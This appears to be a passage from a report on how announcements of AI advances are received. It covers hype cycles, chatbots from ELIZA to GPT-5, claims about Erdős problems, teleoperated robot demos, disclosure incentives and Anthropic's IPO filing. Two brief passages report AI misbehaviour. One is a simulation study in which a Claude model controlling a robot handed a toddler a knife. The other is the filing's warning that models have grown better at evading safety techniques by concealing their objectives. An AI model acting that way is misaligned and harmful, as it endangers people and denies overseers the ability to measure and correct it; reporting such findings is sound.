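| Announcement | Was the subject already famous? | Could outsiders check it? | How soon did people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | Only among specialists | Not until some of them got access | About seven weeks for the wider public |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | No | Anyone could try it | Days |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, 2026 | Some of the problems | A computer could check under half | At once as a whole, but unevenly for single results |
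| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | More than any other in mathematics | A computer could, within hours | Hours |

A famous problem helps an announcement because nobody has to explain why the problem matters. Fame also attracts mistaken claims, and experts learn to ignore them because reading every one carefully would leave little time for anything else. Unterberger (2022) claimed a proof in *The Riemann hypothesis* and had revised it to an eighteenth version by June 2024. Abe's *A rigorous proof of the Riemann hypothesis* had reached version 26 by July 2026.

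Machine checking made such a difference because a proof that passes is probably correct, whether or not its author has a good reputation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that only one in a hundred claimed proofs from respected mathematicians is correct, so any one of them is probably wrong before it is checked. If a false proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the checkers, a claim that passes has about a 99% chance of being correct. For unknown authors, if only one in a thousand claims is correct, the chance after passing is still about 91%.

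Two cases from the history of mathematics suggest the same. Louis de Branges became famous in 1984 for proving the Bieberbach conjecture, a long-standing problem, but mathematicians still did not accept his later claim to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, correct except for a gap, that no general formula can solve equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824.

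Reputation probably matters more at the start, when people decide whether to look. Alpöge was a known mathematician at a famous company, and he had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture four months earlier. A stranger who posted 17 million lines of code might have waited longer for someone to run them.

A less prominent author can also benefit from good timing. Alessandro Masullo hurriedly announced a 940-page attempt on the same day as Alpöge, and admitted it was far from ready. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, so it assumed what it was meant to prove. Masullo's caution didn't stop people from examining his work, though in an ordinary week he would probably have attracted fewer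 volunteers.

When a developer withholds evidence out of caution, its announcement is harder to check, and most results don't have a famous name attached to make up for that. A frightening announcement can get attention without evidence, as the cryptography warnings did, but some people will react to the rumour instead of the announcement. An expert review published the same day, like the one of Anthropic's lattice papers, is a better substitute for the missing evidence.

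Somebody eventually noticed all the AI examples here. Announcements that nobody noticed don't appear in newspapers or histories of AI, so comparing famous cases can't show how often caution leads to obscurity. Sumner and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with every relevant press release from their twenty universities. Of the 213 they could examine for advice, 97 had produced no news story. Researchers could do the same for AI by listing everything the main companies post in a year and checking later how much attention each item received. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be a convenient place to start, since they all appeared on the same day from the same source.

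## How does hype about chatbots and robots affect the reaction to real advances?

People decide whether to believe an announcement about AI partly by how earlier claims turned out, and many of those were exaggerated. Companies have promoted chatbots that misunderstood most requests and robots that people were steering by remote control. This makes it reasonable to doubt the next announcement, but people who learned to doubt AI a few years ago can be slow to notice how much it has improved.

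### Does the hype cycle exist?

Gartner's hype cycle is the best-known account of how opinion about a technology changes. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) lists its stages as a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity". Gartner tells clients they can use its method to see how a technology will evolve and decide whether to invest early or wait.

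The curve adds a burst of excitement, which rises quickly and then fades, to an S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. The sum has a peak, a dip and a plateau. But excitement and performance are different things, so it is unclear what the height of the combined curve measures. A technology can improve quickly while people are losing interest in it.

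Researchers who tested the model found serious problems. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied Gartner's energy reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it, they also counted news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach, and advised Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Three technologies from one industry are a small sample, but Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies when they looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases. They still thought hype was worth studying, and suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of how technologies develop.

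In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, slump and recovery. Many others come into wide use without a slump, and about six in ten of those that do slump never recover. Reaching one stage is therefore weak evidence that the next will follow.

In 2016 Gartner put machine learning at the peak of its hype cycle, with smart robots close behind. An investor who took this as a forecast would have expected several disappointing years for machine learning. Instead, Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and systems that others built with it led to ChatGPT. In summer 2025 Gartner placed generative AI in the trough, reporting that fewer than 30% of AI managers said their chief executives were happy with the return on AI spending. Gartner may have been right about its customers' mood, but that mood was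 a poor guide to what the models could do, since unreleased models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same summer.

### Why hype makes disbelief reasonable

Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 apparent breakthroughs in a year, only 100 of them are real, and companies announce 95 of the real ones. How much a reader should trust an announcement depends on how many of the 900 false ones companies also announce.

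| Share of the 900 mistaken results that companies announce | Real breakthroughs announced | Mistaken ones announced | Chance that an announcement is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20% | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| 50% | 95 | 450 | 17% |

In the last row, a reader who dismisses every announcement is right five times out of six, but misses 95 real breakthroughs. A careful company also suffers when its competitors exaggerate, if readers can't tell the companies apart. Readers who remember which companies have been wrong before can judge new announcements more accurately.

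Someone who doubts a warning may still have good reason to act on it. Suppose the meter company announces that it has found dangerous faults, and a householder thinks there is a 17% chance that this is true. A repair is still worthwhile if the faults would cost the householder more than about six times as much as the repair. If the chance were 68%, the faults would only have to cost more than about one and a half times as much. Hype therefore does the most damage to warnings that are expensive to act on.

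Independent checking can undo much of the damage. Suppose outside experts examine every announcement and approve 99% of the real breakthroughs and 2% of the mistaken ones. Even in the worst row of the table, an approved announcement has a 91% chance of being right. A developer that withholds its evidence from everyone can't benefit from such checking.

How much readers should doubt an announcement also depends on how good AI is. If 500 of the 1,000 results were real, and companies still announced half of the mistaken ones, an announcement would have a 66% chance of being right. Companies would be exaggerating as much as before, but a reader who still assumed a 17% chance would be much too sceptical.

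### Chatbots from ELIZA to GPT-5

People began to overestimate chatbots almost as soon as the first one appeared. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the words around it. If someone typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA could ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

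Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who was developing a similar program, and his colleagues suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum so much that he became a prominent critic of AI.

Fifty years later, companies promised that chatbots would replace many apps and telephone calls. Facebook opened Messenger to business chatbots in April 2016, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg showed how a customer could order flowers by sending a message. In February 2017 The Information reported that Facebook's bots had failed to handle about 70% of requests without human help. In January 2018 Facebook closed M, an assistant that relied heavily on human staff. People who had tried to change a flight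 through one of these bots had good reason to expect little from later ones.

ChatGPT overcame that reputation because people could test it for themselves. Users then began to trust it too much, and in December 2022 Sam Altman warned that it was good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness".

Altman was less restrained about GPT-5. The night before its release in August 2025, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. At the launch, he compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. A chart in the presentation had bars of the wrong height. Altman said GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" because of a fault in the system that chose which version of the model would answer. Many users also missed the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed and soon brought back for paying customers.

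METR's measurements suggested that AI was still improving steadily, although some commentators took the disappointment with GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released that April. But people who had believed the hype were comparing GPT-5 with their expectations rather than with o3. Fifteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

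### Two announcements about Erdős problems

OpenAI made a false claim about mathematics in October 2025 and a similar but true one seven months later. Both were about problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists many of Erdős's problems and records which are still open.

The October claim became stronger as OpenAI's staff repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to a fairly modest post on X. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, followed up by writing that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

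Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted the post, and colleagues who had repeated the claim apologised.

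Bloom described GPT-5's ability to search the literature as "useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration, but the false claim got far more attention. A few days later, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) called the blunder the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The episode was good evidence that OpenAI's executives had been careless, but weak evidence about how far its models would improve.

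Amateurs made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to work on batches of problems. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto announced what they believed was the first solution an AI had found by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. By 4 January, Barreto and Price had solved a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

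That month, a team led by DeepMind reported on a search through 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. The team had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. About 70% of the thirteen answers were therefore old, so it was right to ask whether someone had already solved the problems.

But some people became too sceptical. They assumed that every Erdős problem was trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried it. On 16 April 2026 Bloom responded with a list of ten much harder ones, including the unit distance problem. OpenAI announced a solution to that problem 34 days later.

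The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates it with nine dots. A straight line gives eight pairs an inch apart, while a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Erdős found a grid spacing that gives about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could avoid this.

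OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found such an arrangement. For infinitely many values of *n*, the arrangement gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a number above zero that does not depend on *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. The model used advanced number theory to build a grid in many dimensions, then projected it onto the flat surface.

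This time OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it. They published their own account, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), on the day of the announcement.

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI's staff claimed | GPT-5 had solved ten open problems | An unreleased model had disproved one famous conjecture |
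| What was true | GPT-5 had found existing solutions | The disproof was correct |
| What they released | A post on X | The proof, an edited version of the model's reasoning and the outside account |
| When outsiders checked it | After the announcement | Before the announcement |
| Bloom's verdict | "a dramatic misrepresentation" | "both surprising and impressive" |

Bloom's change of mind is strong evidence, because he had been the most effective critic of the earlier claim. But he gave only "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether the result had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. Daniel Litt, another reviewer, told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had missed something, but he guessed that such problems were not rare. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard complained that the model had not credited similar ideas in earlier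 papers.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős right. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be harder to explain away, and by November he was clearly right.

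The earlier mistake still affected coverage outside mathematics. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* reminded readers of it and said the new announcement faced heavier scrutiny. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* asked whether the result was "an overhyped sleight of hand" and presented the case for each answer. By then, nine mathematicians had publicly explained why the proof worked. Their review seems to have protected the result's credibility among people who could follow it, but other readers had to choose between two confident descriptions.

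OpenAI may have checked more carefully because of the embarrassment in October. It may also have needed the help, since few people know both the geometry and the number theory. It continued to use mathematics for publicity. In July it timed the proof of another old conjecture to the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The timing made the proof a good advertisement but didn't affect whether it was correct.

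Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished work overshadowed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement that September. Readers could reasonably accept the mathematics and still distrust OpenAI, because checking a proof doesn't settle every complaint about it.

### Robots with hidden help

A robot's abilities are easy to exaggerate because videos rarely show who or what is controlling it. Sophia, a robot with a realistic face, was built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. It appeared on television and at conferences, and Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship in October 2017. Much of what it said came from scripts or a chatbot that selected prepared answers. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared it to a conjuring trick. Ben Goertzel, Hanson's chief scientist, admitted that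 it was not ideal for people to think Sophia had human-level intelligence, but said a smiling robot face conveyed the promise of AI better than a technical explanation did.

Tesla's Optimus caused similar confusion in 2024. In January, Elon Musk posted a video of the humanoid robot folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a hand at the edge of the frame making the same movements, and Musk explained that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. In October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles, where Musk told the audience that Optimus would be the biggest product ever. People were remotely controlling much of what the robots did, and one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it.

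The robots did walk and handle objects, so the demonstrations showed real progress in motors, hands and balance. They showed very little about whether AI could decide what the robots should do, which is what matters to someone who wants a robot to clean the kitchen.

Forecasters had already been wrong about robots for decades. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects many of their predictions. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. The paper compares these forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. The comparison is apt because a real advance can follow false predictions, as a real wolf follows the false alarms in the story.

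By late 2025 some experts were warning of an investment bubble. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well by watching videos of people, because videos contain no information about touch. He expected investors to lose a lot of money. In November China's main economic planning agency said the country had more than 150 humanoid robot companies and warned against a flood of nearly identical products.

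### What robots could do in November 2026

A year later, companies had measurements as well as videos. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls robots from text and camera images, and that DeepMind had tested on more than 200 tasks. A Chinese news report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* ("Google unveils its strongest robot model; 96% success in a Mercedes workshop test"; 智东西, 2026), gives some of the scores. Success at closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, and at moving a hanging cup to a table from 29% to 75%. Success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to only 52%.

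DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot autonomously picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container, succeeding 96% of the time. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) put that figure in its headline.

The result is impressive but hard to interpret. Another Chinese report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* ("DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5"; 凤凰网, 2026), points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

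One reader quoted by 智东西 commented that the missing 4% is what matters on an assembly line. If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket and a container needs twenty, the robot would fill only 44% of containers without a mistake. If 96% is the rate for a full container, the robot is much closer to being useful.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts.

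These two numbers don't show that DeepMind's model is better, because the factory robot repeated one task in a place its developers had prepared, while Astra had to handle ten tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Astra's 61 is arguably more surprising, because OpenAI had not built Astra specifically to control robots. But a simulation leaves out some of the friction, wear and clutter of a real house.

Progress was also speeding up. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracked five sets of tests in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. On precision tasks, where Brooks had expected little progress, Playground found no measurable improvement in that year but a large one afterwards.

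Playground also reports that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months, which is accurate but easy to misread. It measures capability by the odds of beating an older system called π0, and the best system's odds reached 104 to 1, or about a 99% chance of winning. Odds one-ninth as high still give a 92% chance, so the system did not become nine times as good at tasks such as washing dishes. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

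OpenAI's marketing apparently left out one of the most striking advances, its Astra model's ability to control a robot arm, which many robotics companies would have put first. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recalls that when OpenAI released the first Astra model on 3 September, it showed videos of the model using a computer and designing objects in three dimensions. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was remarkably good, and the employee's post about it spread widely.

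Better control doesn't make a robot safe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave Claude models the same everyday situations as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well on the written questions, but when Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Models often failed because they misunderstood what was around them. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't predict how often a robot would fail in a home. But someone who dismisses household robots as hype would have no reason to ask for such tests, which are most useful before the robots go on sale.

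### Doubts about profits and doubts about abilities

When people call AI overhyped, they may mean that it can't do what companies claim, or that it won't make as much money as investors hope. These opinions are easy to confuse, but someone can hold one without the other. For example, aeroplanes work well, but many airlines have gone bankrupt.

Most surveys that seem to show disappointment with AI are about money. In October 2025, 54% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey said that AI shares were in a bubble. In a January 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC, 56% of 4,454 chief executives said that AI had neither raised their revenue nor cut their costs. *Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026 by the economist Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, covered almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three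 years.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Many of them evidently thought the technology worked but their companies had not yet learned to use it. On average, they used AI themselves for only an hour and a half a week.

AI researchers were more doubtful about what AI could do. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 79% of those who answered the question disagreed that public perceptions of AI matched reality. Some 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They answered before AI had solved any famous mathematical problem by itself, so the survey is better evidence of what experts believed then than of what AI can do now.

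The public is harder to classify. The Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Being concerned about AI doesn't mean doubting its abilities, since a parent who worries that a chatbot will do a child's homework presumably thinks that it can.

A cautious developer needs to know whether its doubters think AI is incapable or think AI shares are too expensive. Showing that a model can break into electricity meters would answer the first group but would be irrelevant to the second. Newspapers sometimes treat a fall in share prices as a judgment of the technology, and a real warning published that week may look like an attempt to change the subject.

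### What hype contributes

Defenders of hype argue that exaggerated promises attract the money, talent and criticism that real advances need. Goertzel made a version of this argument when he defended Sophia. Investors who believed optimistic forecasts paid for some of the humanoid robots that researchers now use in tests, and an idea that nobody is excited about may never reach the testing stage.

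The Erdős problems offer some support. Once AI companies realised they could use Bloom's website as a benchmark, they devoted large teams and their best models to it. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians solved other important problems within days of the unit distance result, using related techniques. Bloom and three colleagues then disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture. The attention also helped people outside universities. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, discussed a proof with Terence Tao on the website and says the site changed his life.

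Prominent claims also attract critics. Bloom corrected Weil's post quickly because it was about his own website and many people had seen it. If OpenAI had made the same mistake in a dull technical report, it might have gone uncorrected for years. Journalists also learned from Tesla's demonstrations to ask whether a person is controlling a robot, so an honest company now has a reason to disclose this before they ask.

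But hype takes up critics' limited time. Bloom complains that people post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that not even they have read. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to get his own work done. Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because AI can now solve them.

Critics also need something to examine. Bloom could compare Weil's claim with published papers, and viewers could see the hand at the edge of Musk's video. When a company withholds its method and evidence, an exaggerated claim can attract just as much attention, but critics may be unable to show that it is wrong.

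## Do funding incentives reward announcing or silence?

Developers pay for much of their research with investors' money, and investors want evidence that the research is going well, but competitors can read the same evidence. In the economists Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter's model of this dilemma, *Innovation and Communication* (1983), a firm can raise money more cheaply by revealing some of what it knows, but doing so improves its competitors' chances of completing the innovation first. Firms with better knowledge reveal more of it but still withhold some.

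Suppose the meter company has a result that makes it worth $40 million, but investors who don't know about it value the company at $20 million. The company needs another $10 million. If it stays silent, the investors will want a third of the shares, leaving the founders with two-thirds of a company really worth $50 million, or $33.3 million. If it proves the result, it gets a fair price, and the founders' stake is worth $40 million minus whatever competitors take by copying. Disclosure therefore pays only if copying would cost the company less than about $6.7 million.

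Funding incentives favour announcements that convince investors without helping competitors much, such as a test score published without the method. A zero-knowledge proof like Google's can also do this, but only for the few claims that a program can test.

### Why investors read silence as bad news

Suppose many companies each have a result worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Investors know the range but not any company's result, and companies can stay silent but can't lie. If nobody disclosed anything, investors would value every company at the average, 50. Companies above 50 would then disclose their results to get a better price. The average among the rest would fall to 25, so companies above 25 would disclose too, and so on until only the very worst had a reason to stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

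Companies often stay silent about their results, and Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) gives one reason. If disclosure has a cost, such as the help it gives competitors, a company discloses only when its result is good enough to justify that cost. If the cost is 20, a company with a result worth 40 is left with 20 after disclosing it. If every company below 40 stays silent and their results average 20, investors value silent companies at 20 too. A company at 40 is then worth the same whether or not it discloses, so companies above 40 disclose and those below it stay silent.

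| Cost of disclosure | Which companies disclose | What investors think a silent company is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All but the very worst | 0 |
| 20 | Those above 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Those above 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

Silence is less suspicious when companies lose more by announcing, because more of the silent ones have something good to protect. But investors still can't tell which ones do.

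Investors may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty also gives some companies a reason to stay silent. Suppose disclosure is free, but only half the companies have found out what their research is worth. Investors would value a company at 50 if they could tell that it didn't know. A company that knows its result is worth less than about 41 does better by staying silent, because investors can't distinguish it from the companies that don't know yet. AI developers are often in this position, since outsiders rarely know what an unreleased model has done.

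### When the public bears part of the cost

In Verrecchia's model the company pays the whole cost of disclosure, but publishing a dangerous result also puts the public at risk. Suppose that publishing a result costs the company 20 in lost advantage and exposes the public to harm worth another 20. If the company had to pay for both, it would publish only results worth more than 80. Since it pays only for the first, it publishes anything worth more than 40. Out of 100 companies with results spread evenly between 0 and 100, 60 would publish instead of 20.

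A company that withholds a dangerous result loses money. If the result is worth 70, the company would get 50 by publishing but only 20 by staying silent, because investors assume that silent companies have weak results. If the law made every company pay for the harm its published results cause, the same company would get 30 by publishing and 40 by staying silent. Withholding would then be more profitable, partly because investors would stop treating silence as a sign of failure.

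Incentives can also discourage disclosure that would benefit the public. A warning about faulty meters might save householders a lot of money, but the company that found the faults would get none of it. If the warning would also help a competitor, the company may stay silent when it ought to speak.

In the model, disclosure only changes the price at which investors buy shares. Real publications also help other scientists, so the model leaves out most of what makes them valuable. Readers can therefore use its numbers to judge the direction of the incentive, but not how much publication would be best.

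### Raising money in private

Private AI companies can partly avoid the dilemma because they raise money from a small number of large backers. They can show their evidence to a few investors who agree to keep it confidential, so competitors learn that an investor was impressed but don't see the evidence.

Some investors don't need much evidence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and, according to press reports, another $2 billion the following April at a valuation of $32 billion. At the time it had no product and had published almost no research. Investors were presumably paying for Sutskever's record, which he had built mostly by publishing. An unknown researcher with an equally good secret would have found it much harder to raise the money.

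A rich company has less reason to disclose anything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It could have withheld any single result that month without running short of money. But he also counted roughly $800 billion of commitments for computing power, so Anthropic will need investors' confidence for years.

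### Does promotion pay?

Exaggeration probably helps scientists get grants. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), Hao Peng and colleagues measured the percentage of promotional words in each of tens of thousands of successful and unsuccessful applications to two American government agencies and a Danish foundation. A higher percentage was associated with up to twice the chance of funding.

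Peng and colleagues also found that applications with more promotional language tended to be more innovative, and that the funded ones led to papers with more citations. People with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically, so adding promotional language to an application might not double its chances. The study can't fully separate the effect of the idea from that of the language, but a cautious applicant can take little comfort from it.

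Stock market investors have been much easier to impress. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999, for example by adding ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than otherwise expected. Companies that did little business online gained about as much as the rest, and the gains didn't soon disappear. After the crash, Cooper, Rau and three others found that companies also gained by removing the ".com". In both periods, investors were apparently paying for a fashionable name.

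The evidence on AI is rougher. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that were generally classed as AI companies, and found no evidence that AI was important to the business of about 40% of them. Companies with the AI label raised between 15% and 50% more in each funding round than other technology companies. Some of the misleading labels came from websites that sort start-ups into categories, so the companies hadn't always exaggerated, but they had little reason to object. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the technology, which the ".com" study could.

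All this evidence concerns words that are easy to add. It suggests that investors reward companies for signalling that they are in the right business, which a company can do without publishing a result.

### The cost of being second

A researcher who withholds a result also risks losing the credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured this loss in *Scooped!*, using a public database that records when biologists deposit protein structures, which they do before publication. The dates let Hill and Stein find teams that had worked on the same protein without knowing they were competing, and compare the team that came out first with the other.

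The losers were only slightly less likely to publish, but they were less likely to get into a leading journal, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. The effect on their careers was modest. Scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much bigger penalty.

That fear can itself do damage. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that teams competed most over the most promising proteins, and finished this work faster and less carefully. The pattern was weaker among groups whose funders cared less about being first. A developer racing to announce a frightening result might similarly skip the checks that would show it was wrong, or announce it without allowing weeks for somebody to repair the meters.

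A second team's structure of the same protein is still useful because it confirms the first. A company that comes second with a famous proof may get far less than 80% of the attention, so the penalty for coming second is probably larger for the results that AI companies most like to announce.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it had to explain to investors how caution might affect their money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before first selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They can therefore delay a profitable product for safety, but this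 duty doesn't specify how long they should wait or how much money they should give up.

Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to overrule Anthropic's decision-makers. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the directors, and a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But the founders and staff also own shares, so the decision-makers still lose money when the share price falls.

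Anthropic held back a model while preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Anthropic was not slowing its AI development in general. The disclosure let investors know that the company had a better model than those it was selling, so withholding it was not purely a sacrifice.

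By September, Anthropic was emphasising convenience, saying that its new models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI, which was further from a listing, warned customers that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. The contrast fits the idea that a coming share sale makes a company play down the inconvenience of safeguards. But Anthropic may also have built more accurate safeguards, which would benefit both customers and safety.

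Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to look like a normal company in the filing by downplaying both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company, but wanted its other proposals for slowing development to apply to the whole industry. He also thought its core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic warned it would lose to its rivals if this failed. An investor who believes that warning will not want Anthropic to pause alone.

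Even so, Anthropic's list of risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

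The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that Anthropic could previously discuss such risks with little downside and even benefit commercially, because doing so distinguished it from competitors. In a share offering, the same statements carry legal liability. That makes them more credible as evidence of what managers believe, but lawyers also have a reason to list every conceivable danger, because the company can point to its warning if investors lose money after a disaster.

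The filing also illustrates the problem of costs that a company doesn't bear. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most their $1 trillion and other people bear the rest. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. Securities law wasn't designed to produce one, because it bases disclosure on what a reasonable investor would want to know.

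### Publicity around a share sale

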